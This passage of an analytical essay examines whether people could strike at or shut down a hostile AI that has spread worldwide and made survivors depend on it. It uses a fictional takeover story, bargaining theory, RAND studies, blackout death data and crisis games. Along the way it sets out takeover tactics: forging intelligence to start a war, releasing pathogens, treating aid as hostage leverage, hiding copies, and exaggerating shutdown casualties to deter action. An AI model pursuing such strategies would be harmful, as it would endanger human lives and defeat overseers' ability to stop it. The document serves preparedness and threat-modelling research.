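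The AI, U3, takes over the data centers of the company that trained it. It builds bases on every major continent, under large canopies that make them harder to see from space, and stocks them with AI chips, excavators, machine tools and weapons. It tricks the United States and China into a war by forging intelligence and faking an order to an American warship. Within two weeks, both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 then releases a mixture of pathogens from 20 airports. Some are *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, against which people and animals have no immunity. U3 has already vaccinated some criminal gangs and cult leaders, or mailed them hazmat suits, and it now invites them to work at its bases. Cameras and microphones watch them constantly, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears by morning.

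U3 reveals itself to heads of state when a fifth of humanity is dead and forecasters expect half to be dead within two weeks. It offers vaccines and crops that resist mirror life in exchange for surrender. The United States and China ignore it. Russia tests samples, finds that they work and surrenders completely. U3's soldiers then fasten an explosive around Putin's neck.

The United States and China respond by launching nuclear missiles at Russian cities. Analysts in makeshift shelters search satellite images for suspicious camps, and the two militaries fire their few remaining long-range missiles at the camps they find. Many camps contain only a few soldiers and empty boxes. U3 keeps its real bases moving, uses malware to overheat satellites, and crashes drones into reconnaissance planes. The old militaries can't find anyone to repair or replace their equipment, while U3's factories produce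 more weapons every day. By January 2027, only 3 percent of humanity is alive.

Dependence doesn't stop the American and Chinese governments from bombing U3's camps. Their economies have already collapsed, so the strikes do very little harm to their own people. In the rule from the first section, *C* (the deaths a strike causes by taking away services) is close to zero, at least for attacks on the camps. The strikes fail because *e*, the share of future deaths they would prevent, is also close to zero. The governments might have won if they had kept more missiles and known where to aim them.

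Even Russia might not have depended on U3's aid for long. People can grow more of a resistant crop from its own seed, and they might learn to make a vaccine by studying working samples. U3 seems to rely on the explosive to keep Russia obedient, which makes sense if others could soon provide the same aid.

U3 still needs some people. Its recruits set up the first production lines, and robots don't outnumber human workers until 2031. A commenter on Clymer's story objects that 3 percent of humanity couldn't keep all the necessary industry running. Three percent is about 240 million people, more than the tens of millions that Ajeya Cotra guesses today's AI systems need, but most of them are starving in isolation, and U3's soldiers have to pry open attics to find them. U3 might manage if it has built the right factories beforehand. Otherwise, it needs far more people alive and working, and has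 to strike the kind of bargain Shulman describes.

### Aid as a way of taking hostages

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes between taking something by force and making someone hand it over. He argues that brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the victim. An attacker can remove people as an obstacle by killing them, but to get people to run a power plant, it has to threaten harm that they can avoid by complying.

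Hostages are the purest example. Schelling describes Genghis Khan forcing captives to march ahead of his army, and mentions reports that North Korean and Chinese forces housed prisoners of war near strategic targets to discourage bombing. Hospital servers in the same building as an AI's chips could also discourage bombing, even if nobody put them there for that reason.

But Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the book, that "one more step and I shoot" deters people only if they believe that stopping will save them. An AI that threatens to cut off aid therefore has to convince survivors that the aid will continue if they hold back and stop if they strike.

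Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI's medicine is keeping 10 million people alive. Survivors think there is a 60 percent chance that the supply will continue if they hold back and a 10 percent chance if they strike. They therefore expect 6 million of these people to live if they hold back and 1 million if they strike, and *C* is the difference, 5 million. *C* would be zero, and the aid wouldn't protect the AI, if survivors were sure the AI would cut them off whatever they did or if they could make the medicine themselves.

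A threat to stop the aid is fairly easy to believe. If the strike destroys the only factories that can make the medicine, the AI doesn't have to carry out a threat. If the factories survive, it just has to stop delivering. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling notes that cutting off someone's food may work when they wouldn't believe a threat to kill them outright, because the harm starts small and they can end it by giving in. He gives an example from June 1945, when French troops occupying part of northern Italy announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. The French couldn't do without the supplies, and they withdrew.

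An AI that still needs workers has more trouble making a threat to cut off aid believable, because letting them die would hurt it too. Survivors might reasonably guess that it would keep feeding the engineers at its power stations even after an attack on its infrastructure. To convince them otherwise, the AI might have to give up control of deliveries in advance, perhaps by handing them to a simpler program that stops them automatically after such an attack.

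What the AI demands also matters. Schelling calls a threat meant to stop someone from acting *deterrence*, and one meant to make them act *compellence*. "Don't bomb the data centers" is deterrence. It needs no deadline, everyone can see whether the survivors have obeyed, and each week without an attack gives them a little more reason to think that obeying works. "Surrender your army and build me a robot factory" is compellence, and it leaves open how soon the survivors must act, how much they must do and what the AI will demand next. Schelling remarks that blackmailers have the same trouble with their assurances. Survivors might therefore agree not to bomb an AI long before they agreed to carry out its orders, and that might be enough for an AI that is building its own robots.

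### Why a killer's promise is hard to believe

The AI's promise of aid is much less credible than its threat. In Clymer's story, the Russian government checks that the vaccine works before surrendering, but no laboratory test could show whether U3 would still want Russians alive in five years.

A believable promise would help the AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but needs the prisoner to promise not to go to the police, and the two may find no way to make that promise binding. The survivors would also need to make a believable promise, because they could accept the AI's medicine and then bomb it anyway.

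Schelling suggests dealing in small instalments. Two people who don't trust each other with a million dollars might each put in a little at a time, so that neither risks more than one payment. The AI could deliver a week's medicine for every week the survivors don't attack. Both sides would have something to lose by cheating, as long as each still needed the other the following week.

Survivors who surrender can't count on the AI's aid for long. While the AI needs human labor, it has a practical reason to keep its promise. Once robots can do the work, the survivors are useful only as hostages to discourage attacks, and only while someone could still attack successfully. *But why would the AI kill us?* compares them to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The same post adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which gives an AI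 a reason to get rid of them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how people could also die after an AI has won, either because killing them helps it keep power or because its industry expands until they can't survive.

Survivors could also threaten to destroy the AI's hardware, but Shulman doubts that this would restrain it for long. Developers constantly create and delete copies of AI systems, so one that emerges from training with hostile goals may not mind losing most of its copies. He imagines the AI building *seeds*, isolated facilities with enough equipment to rebuild industry from nothing. It could then use weapons of mass destruction freely, since one surviving seed would be enough to start again. He thinks a seed would be extremely hard to build, because chip supply chains are enormous and the AI would first have to invent much more compact ways of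 manufacturing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a slower version, in which an AI uses hacked robots to subdue resistance and then gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model of war to explain why a bargain like this could fail even if it would leave both sides better off. In the model, two sides can agree to split a pot of resources, or fight for the whole pot and destroy part of it. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of the pot, fighting gets each side 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent on average. Both sides would therefore do better with any split that gives each more than 40 percent.

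But suppose the AI's chance of winning a later war is 90 percent. Humanity could then expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent from fighting, so the AI could abandon the old agreement and offer people 9 percent. If people foresee this, they have a reason to fight now, while they can still expect 40 percent. Goldstein applies this to AI in general, and argues that the danger grows if an AI's abilities improve quickly or in sudden jumps. A deal in which the AI agreed to stop improving might help, but the AI would have to give up the advantage that makes waiting attractive.

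Survivors can foresee a betrayal and still not know how to win. The AI can also attack first if it predicts that people will want to strike early. Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a much stronger AI would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

Schelling advises anyone who expects a threat to act before the other side makes it, or to be unreachable. A racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never home. A government might order its missile crews to ignore all messages once they had confirmed an AI attack. It would have to give this order, and the AI would have to know about it, before the AI committed itself to the threat. Otherwise the crews would strike and the AI would retaliate, which is the worst result for both.

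In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects an AI takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone, partly because people would fight back. If he is right, a long truce between an AI and the survivors of a mass killing is unlikely, because people would either defeat the AI, lose completely or never suffer a mass killing.

### Why survivors might accept anyway

Patel put a version of this argument to Shulman, asking whether governments wouldn't see that losing most of their population was better than losing all power to an AI. Shulman answered that governments would be choosing between certain death now and a promise that might be true or at least give them time to catch up.

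On Clymer's numbers, people might accept even a promise that U3 would probably break. A fifth of humanity is dead and half is expected to be dead within two weeks, so a survivor has roughly a 38 percent chance of dying in that time. Suppose a survivor who refuses U3's offer has a 3 percent chance of reaching next January, which is the share of humanity that does. Surrender would then give better odds even if there were only a 10 percent chance that U3 would keep its word, so the likelihood of betrayal would be a weak reason to refuse. The survivor might still refuse out of anger, or because surrendering would help U3 kill others.

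In Clymer's story, U3 keeps its promise to some extent. It retains a little of its original morality, enough to use the few resources needed to house the remaining people in glass domes with gardens and robot servants.

Survivors might accept the aid, hoping to recover their strength and rebel later. Shulman thinks this would fail once an AI controlled their territory, because billions of smartphones already have the cameras and microphones it would need to watch everyone. An AI could also force people to wear a device that killed them if they rebelled. Survivors who planned to rebel later would therefore have to keep control of their weapons while taking the aid, and the AI might refuse to help them on those terms.

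Governments would also have to agree with each other. In the first section's example, a strike averts 10 million expected deaths and causes 3 million. Suppose one country accepts the AI's aid and protects enough of its servers that a strike elsewhere would prevent only 20 percent of future deaths instead of half. The strike would then avert 4 million expected deaths and still cause 3 million. If the protected country would retaliate by killing more than another million people, the others would do better not to strike.

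Other governments could attack the protected country too, as the United States and China do in Clymer's story, but they would be killing its people. Its government might have accepted the AI's medicine because its hospitals were full. A government that would rather fight may also give up if it expects its neighbors to surrender, because its own strike would then be unlikely to work and the AI would still retaliate. One frightened government can therefore give the AI a lot of protection, even if most others are willing to accept terrible losses.

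### Striking now or later

Instead of striking now, the survivors could wait to see what the AI does and then decide whether to strike. Suppose striking now has the same values as in the first section (*e* = 0.5, *q* = 0.4, *H* = 50 million and *C* = 3 million). It then saves 7 million lives on average compared with never striking.

During the delay, the AI makes more copies of itself and people come to rely on it more. By the later date, *e* has fallen to 0.2 and *C* has risen to 8 million. For simplicity, suppose the AI does no harm in the meantime.

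If the survivors wait, they might learn whether the AI is hostile. Suppose they would learn this for certain, which is more than they could realistically expect. If it isn't hostile (a 60 percent chance), they don't strike, and they avoid killing 3 million people needlessly. If it is hostile, they strike, which averts 0.2 × 50 million = 10 million deaths and causes 8 million. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × (10 − 8) = 0.8 million lives, far less than the 7 million from striking now.

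Waiting would have no value if the survivors learned nothing in the meantime. A late strike would avert only 4 million expected deaths and cause 8 million, so they would never launch it. The delay would therefore make the AI safe from them, whatever its intentions.

With numbers for the two dates marked 1 and 2, the comparison is:

**Strike now: e₁ × q × H − C₁**

**Wait and learn: q × (e₂ × H − C₂), or zero if that is negative**

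Different assumptions can reverse the answer. The table gives the average number of lives saved, in millions, compared with never striking.

| What changes | Strike now | Wait and learn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 7 | 0.8 |
| The delay makes a strike no harder or costlier (*e* stays at 0.5, *C* at 3 million) | 7 | 8.8 |
| Survivors replace all the AI's services during the delay (*e* = 0.2, *C* = 0) | 7 | 4 |
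| The AI is less likely to do further harm (*q* = 0.1) | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Striking now provokes a plague that kills 7 million, but striking later doesn't | 0 | 0.8 |

If the AI isn't spreading and people aren't becoming more dependent on it, survivors should wait for the evidence. Waiting is still better if the AI spreads a little, as long as *C* stays at 3 million and *e* stays above 0.41. But if *C* rises to 8 million, striking now is slightly better even if *e* doesn't fall.

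Building replacements for the AI's services makes waiting much less dangerous, but in this example it doesn't offset the danger of the AI spreading. Survivors who wanted to wait would also need to confine the AI, perhaps by cutting its network links and refusing to let it build robots. An AI that meant to betray them would have good reason to object, but a harmless one that feared being bombed might object too.

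The threat of retaliation could also give survivors a reason to delay a strike, but only if they used the time to protect themselves, for example by developing a vaccine against the second plague. If a later strike would provoke the same plague, it would never be worth launching in this example, so they would gain nothing by waiting.

The case for waiting would be weaker if people were harmed during the delay, or if the survivors learned little about the AI's intentions in that time. A hostile AI that was waiting for its robots would deliver medicine on time and hurt nobody, just as a harmless one would, so the survivors might discover its hostility only after the robots were ready.

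With the original values for everything else, waiting is better than striking now only if *q* is below about 0.13. An AI that had openly killed a large part of humanity would have to persuade the survivors that the chance of it killing more was below about one in eight. It might persuade them for a while if they could see that it still needed them to run its power plants. But their estimate should rise with every worker it replaced, and by then their chance of destroying it would be falling.

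## What it would cost to switch off a widespread AI

Once an AI has copied itself around the world, destroying a few data centers achieves little. Governments would have to disable electronics, networks or power across whole continents, where the survivors also live. A broader measure reaches more copies of the AI, which raises *e*, the share of future deaths the measure prevents. It also cuts more people off from services they need, which raises *C*, the deaths the measure causes.

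### Measures that could reach an AI anywhere

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organization RAND, examined three: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and software designed to fight the AI. He left out bombing power plants and data centers because it would be hard to do on a global scale.

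A nuclear weapon exploded in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy the electronics attached to them, so using one would be a strike rather than a reversible shutdown. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse (more than three quarters of the maximum) over about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150. The explosions would have to be some time apart, because each one disturbs the part of the atmosphere that creates the pulse, and nobody knows how long it takes to recover.

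Vermeer thinks an electromagnetic pulse would make sense only under four conditions. It would have to damage enough of the electronics the AI uses. The United States would need enough suitable weapons. Other nuclear powers would have to not fire back, even though the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war. And the pulse would have to hurt the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it hurt people's efforts to survive.

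The first condition is very uncertain. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities weaken it even more. Long wires pick up more of its energy than short ones, so it could do more harm to the power grid than to the chips. If the AI had its own generators or solar panels, it would keep running while hospitals lost power.

The last condition shows that *C* is incomplete, because survivors need electricity and computers to fight as well as to keep patients alive. Vermeer warns that if the AI survives in shielded robots or returns from a backup, people will have crippled the equipment they need against it. In the rule's terms, this lowers *e*.

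He concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. He thinks authorities who know which machines they need to stop would probably do better to cut power to a group of data centers or a region. He doesn't assess such local measures in detail, so his pessimism applies to an AI that is already everywhere, or whose location nobody knows.

Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly, but Vermeer doubts that it would work. The United States might disrupt most of the internet for a while if it could gain control of many organizations at once, some of them abroad. Physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. A capable AI might also find ways to communicate that people couldn't use, in which case the shutdown would hamper people more than the AI. Industrial controls, banking, traffic systems, public safety and the military all rely on the internet. Even a successful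 shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from millions of machines, and coordinate that work without going online.

The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. Vermeer suggests "digital vermin", programs that spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes copies of the rogue AI. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

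A hunter/killer would have a big advantage in computing power, because people could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI relied on stolen machines. A government that had bombed its own data centers, or burned them out with an electromagnetic pulse, would have nowhere to run the hunter/killer, its best weapon. This is a reason to spare data centers even apart from the needs of hospitals.

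### The pressure to switch everything back on

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before RAND published it, sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 covers measures that affect at most a single facility, such as isolating one system. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centers, disrupting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure over a wide area. He expects few cases to require something between shutting down a single data center and a much larger shutdown, because an AI that has spread beyond one data center has probably reached more than two or three.

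Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, but he doesn't estimate how many of them would die. Because of this harm, he would reserve such a shutdown for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. He would also want leaders to be extremely confident about the threat first, though he admits they may not be able to reach that confidence quickly. A Class 1 shutdown would be harmful too, because supply chains rely so heavily on computers that losing them for days could be catastrophic.

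A shutdown causes more harm every day it lasts, while a contained AI might simply wait, showing no activity. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that has hidden pieces of itself on people's devices, with a program that follows the news and revives it when restrictions ease. He thinks leaders who saw people dying for lack of power, and no attacks by the AI, would be very tempted to restore the systems before anyone had removed the threat.

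Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blackout is killing 20,000 people a day. Officials think there is a 5 percent chance that a working copy of the AI remains, and that it would kill 10 million people if it returned. Keeping the power off for another week to search for it would cut this chance to 3 percent. That would save 0.02 × 10 million = 200,000 lives on average, while the blackout would kill 140,000 people, so the power should stay off. But the government would struggle to justify this to the victims' families, who would demand that it turn the power back on, because nobody could ever identify the people saved by waiting.

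Gruetzemacher suggests that the AI might stay contained if power were restored but networks, including personal devices, stayed disconnected. Hospitals and water pumps could then run again, though without much of their usual software. Replacing all computing and network equipment would make people almost certain that the AI was gone. He doubts that any government would do this unless the AI had come close to destroying humanity. Survivors of a mass killing might well be willing, but they would need working chip factories.

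### What long blackouts have done

Deaths in real blackouts give some idea of *C*. Most long blackouts follow storms, so researchers have to work out how many people would have died without the blackout.

On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would normally have died that week. In Spain, 167 more people than predicted died on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Spanish officials had confirmed seven deaths. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase.

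Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. Some very frail people may have died only a few days early. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's official monitoring system to estimate 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with a range of −35 to 330. A ten-hour blackout in spring evidently causes too few deaths, by national standards, for statisticians to detect easily.

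Texas fared much worse in February 2021. A winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment, and the grid operator cut power to large areas to keep the whole system from collapsing. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* puts the number of people who lost power at roughly 12 million. BuzzFeed News cites a higher figure from a University of Houston study, which found that more than two thirds of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours.

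Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the 2021 freeze. BuzzFeed News estimated that the storm and blackout killed 702 people, with a range of 426 to 978, by comparing deaths in the worst week with the number expected. The economist Ariel Karlinsky later estimated 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). The state health department replied that it had published a count, which included only deaths that a medical examiner or coroner had linked to the freeze. Karlinsky answered that a record might list "heart attack" as the cause of death when the heart attack happened because a blackout had stopped someone's life support.

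Neighboring states had the same storm but mostly kept their power, and their death rates didn't jump. Karlinsky infers from this that the blackout caused most of the Texas deaths. He is probably right, but the blackout was so deadly because it was freezing. Hypothermia was the main cause of death in the official count. According to the Texas Tribune (2022), traffic accidents made up 9 percent and falls 4 percent, and many of those deaths would presumably have happened without the blackout. Deaths from carbon monoxide (8 percent) and fires (4 percent) are more likely to have come from people trying to keep warm without electricity.

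*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed about 45,000 long-term residents of Texas nursing homes who went through the same storm. Of these, 8,500 lived in homes that reported losing power or water. Death rates had been falling at all the homes as residents got COVID-19 vaccines. They fell less at the homes with outages, a difference of 0.13 percentage points a week, or about ten extra deaths a week among those 8,500 people.

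The difference was larger, at 0.6 points, in homes that lost both power and water, while homes that lost only power showed no statistically significant difference. But Downer and colleagues left out the week of the storm and the week after it, so their results don't include anyone who died during the blackout. The results suggest that harm can continue for weeks after the power returns, and that a nursing home can cope with losing electricity much better if it still has water.

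Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, caused the longest blackout in US history, according to *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*. Restoring power to most residents took more than 200 days, and *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that only 9 of 68 hospitals had power back after a month. Dialysis clinics seem to have run short of generator fuel and clean water.

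Puerto Rico's government first reported 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria and later accepted an estimate of 2,975 over about six months. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500, and *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* mentions a Harvard survey that suggested it might be as high as 4,645. Cowan and colleagues found that deaths from heart disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and sepsis were higher than in the same months a year earlier, but deaths from cancer were not.

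None of these figures separates the effects of the blackout from those of the hurricane itself, which also flooded homes, blocked roads and cut off water to about half the population. Deaths from chronic disease over several months seem to result more from failed services than from wind, but services could have failed because clinics flooded or doctors were missing, as well as because the power was out. The 2,975 deaths are best treated as the combined effect of the blackout and everything else the hurricane disrupted.

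| Blackout | Length | Extra deaths | Per million people |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 | 4 |
| Texas, 2021 | 42 hours on average for those affected | 702 | 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | More than 200 days for most people to get power back | 2,975 | 900 |

The Puerto Rican blackout lasted dozens of times as long as the Texas one for most people, and it killed about 40 times as many people per capita. This comparison shows no sign of deaths accelerating as a blackout goes on. The strike in the first section's example caused 3 million deaths by taking away services, about as many as would die if 3.3 billion people went through what Puerto Rico did.

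But Puerto Rico had help from outside. Clinics brought in generators, medical supplies and water filters from the mainland, and residents could leave. Even the Texas blackout was so widespread that cities that normally send each other ambulances were all in trouble. "There was no one coming," a Houston disaster coordinator told BuzzFeed News. If a whole continent lost power, there might be nobody to send generators, and after a mass killing there would be fewer people to repair the lines.

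Blackouts also show only part of what survivors might lose. An internet shutdown would be more like what happened to Ireland's health service in 2021 and South Korea's government in 2025, which lost the use of many of their computers while the power stayed on.

### Would most Americans die?

People who discuss electromagnetic pulses often cite a far more frightening figure, that 90 percent of Americans could die if the country lost power for a year. They usually attribute it to the EMP Commission, a group of experts that Congress set up to study the threat.

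The number comes from *One Second After*, a thriller by William Forstchen in which a pulse attack leaves nine tenths of the population dead within a year. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the plot at a congressional hearing in July 2008, before the book came out, and suggested that the death toll was realistic. William Graham, the commission's chairman, answered that it was in the right range. Graham acknowledged that no country of 300 million people had ever lost its infrastructure, but he reasoned that the United States could probably support about 30 million people as a mainly rural economy, as it had in an earlier era. In its report that year, the commission warned that many people might die for lack of basic necessities, but didn't estimate how many.

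This is Samuel Butler's argument about steam power, with numbers added. It has some force because few Americans now farm, and modern farms need fuel, fertilizer, pumps and trucks.

About 30 million people once lived in the United States without electricity, but that doesn't mean only 30 million could. The population was still growing quickly at the time. People today also know much that their ancestors didn't, and would have some vehicles, tools and stored grain. Above all, the estimate assumes that the country wouldn't restore much of its power within a year or get much help from abroad. If both assumptions held, the food in a city's shops couldn't feed its people for a year, so the death rate would probably be far higher than Puerto Rico's, though nobody has measured how much higher.

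Puerto Rico lost about 0.09 percent of its people, a thousandth of the share lost in the novel. Suppose a country has 300 million survivors, the AI would kill all of them if left running (*H*), and a strike would prevent half of those deaths (*e* = 0.5). The table shows how sure the survivors must be that the AI will kill them for a strike to save lives on average.

| Share of survivors killed by the loss of power | Deaths (*C*) | Strike if *q* is above |
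|---|---:|---:|
| 0.09% (Puerto Rico's rate) | 270,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 million | 2% |
| 10% | 30 million | 20% |
| 90% (the novel) | 270 million | Never |

If people died at Puerto Rico's rate, their dependence on electricity would give the AI almost no protection, because even a slight suspicion that it meant to kill everyone would justify a strike. At ten times that rate, a probability of about 2 percent would still be enough. If the novel is right, survivors shouldn't strike even if they are certain that the AI means to kill everyone, since the strike would save 150 million people and kill 270 million.

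An AI could therefore gain by exaggerating how many people a blackout would kill. It couldn't easily make a blackout kill 90 percent of a country, but it might persuade leaders that one would. It would help that the chairman of an official commission had endorsed that figure.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can survive it. Preparing for blackouts would therefore weaken the AI's protection before any shutdown. He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no country has acted on their work, though. He puts medicines and backup power next.

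He gives no examples of leaders who held back because a shutdown looked too deadly, or who went ahead because they had prepared. Texas in 2021 is a partial counterexample. The grid operator cut power to millions of people in freezing weather, with little preparation, because it expected to lose the whole grid otherwise. Dependence on electricity was both why the operator ordered the blackout and why it did so much harm. But the operator could see the grid failing, while leaders facing a rogue AI might have only an argument that it was about to attack.

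Still, the arithmetic supports Gruetzemacher. If preparation cut the share of people a blackout would kill from 10 percent to 5, the threshold in the table would fall from 20 percent to 10. Preparation would also give people longer to look for hidden copies. In the earlier example, 140,000 people died during a week of searching. With enough generators and food to bring deaths down to 5,000 a day, 35,000 would die in that week, and leaders could more easily resist calls to turn everything back on.

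The blackouts suggest that preparation would help most by keeping medical care and heating available. BuzzFeed News describes an 80-year-old man in Texas who drove to his dialysis appointment, found the clinic closed because it had no power, and died in his cold home the next morning. An 89-year-old woman died after her oxygen supply had been off for about 18 hours. Generators at dialysis clinics, batteries for oxygen machines and heated shelters would have been cheap compared with rebuilding the grid. The nursing home results suggest that protecting the water supply would help too. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that backup power and a more centralized system of elderly care might help explain why they found no increase in deaths in Portugal, but they couldn't test this.

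Backup generators need fuel, and fuel deliveries need roads, drivers and usually computers, so equipment that gets a hospital through two days may be useless after two weeks. In a shutdown that lasts months, people would need to grow food, make medicine and treat water without the main grid. That is much harder to prepare for, and no ordinary storm would test the preparations.

Governments have other reasons to pay for some of this. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) bases its case for resilience on competition between countries and companies.

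Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become common, though most would be far smaller than a global catastrophe. Jackson also argues that a country that copes with them well could overtake one that adopted advanced AI first. So even a government that didn't believe in rogue AI might buy backup equipment.

Even with supplies, leaders would need to know when to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI escaping control should set off an emergency response, and recommended that developers prepare containment measures in advance. Participants in the RAND crisis exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also wanted a plan and sturdier infrastructure before a crisis.

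Making a shutdown less deadly could also lead to more false alarms. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are mostly unsuitable for the gravest class of shutdown, because a mistake would do so much harm. If a blackout would kill fewer people, leaders could reasonably order one on weaker evidence, but only if their preparations worked. Gruetzemacher is unsure whether government plans could handle a nationwide crisis. A leader who didn't know that most of a planned stockpile was missing might order a blackout that killed millions of people when they expected it to kill thousands.

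## How officials chose in simulated AI crises

No government has yet had to decide whether to shut down a rogue AI that was killing many of its people, but RAND has run short games in which current and former officials make similar decisions.

### A cyberattack of unknown origin

In the Robot Insurgency game, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the game, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025.

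The game begins with a massive cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are happening around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. After the players discuss what to do, the story jumps ahead a week, and they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate with the players, and their motives are unknown.

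Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts. The findings therefore reflect what analysts think a government should do at least as much as what officials would do.

In every run, participants wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure before the attack reached it. They also listed a few steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, including isolating data centers that might be compromised.

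Most of the players' other options depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time, but isolating a data center made sense in both cases. It is also a reversible shutdown that affects relatively few people, so under the rule in the first section it can be worthwhile even if the chance of further harm is small.

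The players found it hard to choose a response when they didn't know who had attacked, but not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them toward more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. An AI that hoped to benefit from confusion would therefore want people to be unsure who attacked them but confident that the attacks were over. Sable manages both for a while by letting a human researcher take the blame.

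Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants in every run wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer thinks may not be viable.

### Unwilling, unable or uninformed

The players were much less sure about a wide shutdown. An official who hesitates over one might be unwilling to order it, unable to carry it out, or waiting for information. Unwilling officials would leave the AI running even with a working switch and a reliable damage estimate, while those who were only unable would use the switch as soon as someone built it. Dependence protects the AI from unwilling officials, and perhaps from those waiting for information until they get their estimate.

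Much of the hesitation in Robot Insurgency came from doubt, raised in every run, that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of computer-controlled machines. The government would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made and operated them, including some abroad. A machine already under the AI's control might ignore a shutdown command, so some players suggested building physical switches into the equipment. Many thought the agents had spread so far by the second half of the game that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

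The officials were probably right to worry. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the power to an escaped AI. According to the paper, a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. Even then, the government would realistically have to go through the courts unless private companies acted voluntarily. A government that had lost much of its population might ignore the law, but backup generators could still keep data centers running, as they did in two recent events when data centers lost their grid connection.

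The players also lacked information, and nobody had figures for what they wanted to know. They didn't know which infrastructure most needed protecting, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects and wanted estimates of them. In effect, they were asking for *C*, the deaths a measure causes, although they also worried about damage that kills nobody. They asked what attacks might come next, which bears on *q* and *H*, and whether a shutdown would work, which bears on *e*.

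Players asked what harm a shutdown would do, which is different from refusing to order one. But they would have had little reason to ask if they thought people could easily manage without the systems. They wanted plans for targeted shutdowns partly to avoid catastrophic effects on US residents. Dependence on the systems therefore seems to have made them prefer narrower measures, but not inaction. This preference gives very little protection to an AI in a single data center, but more to one that has spread everywhere, because narrow measures can't reach all of it.

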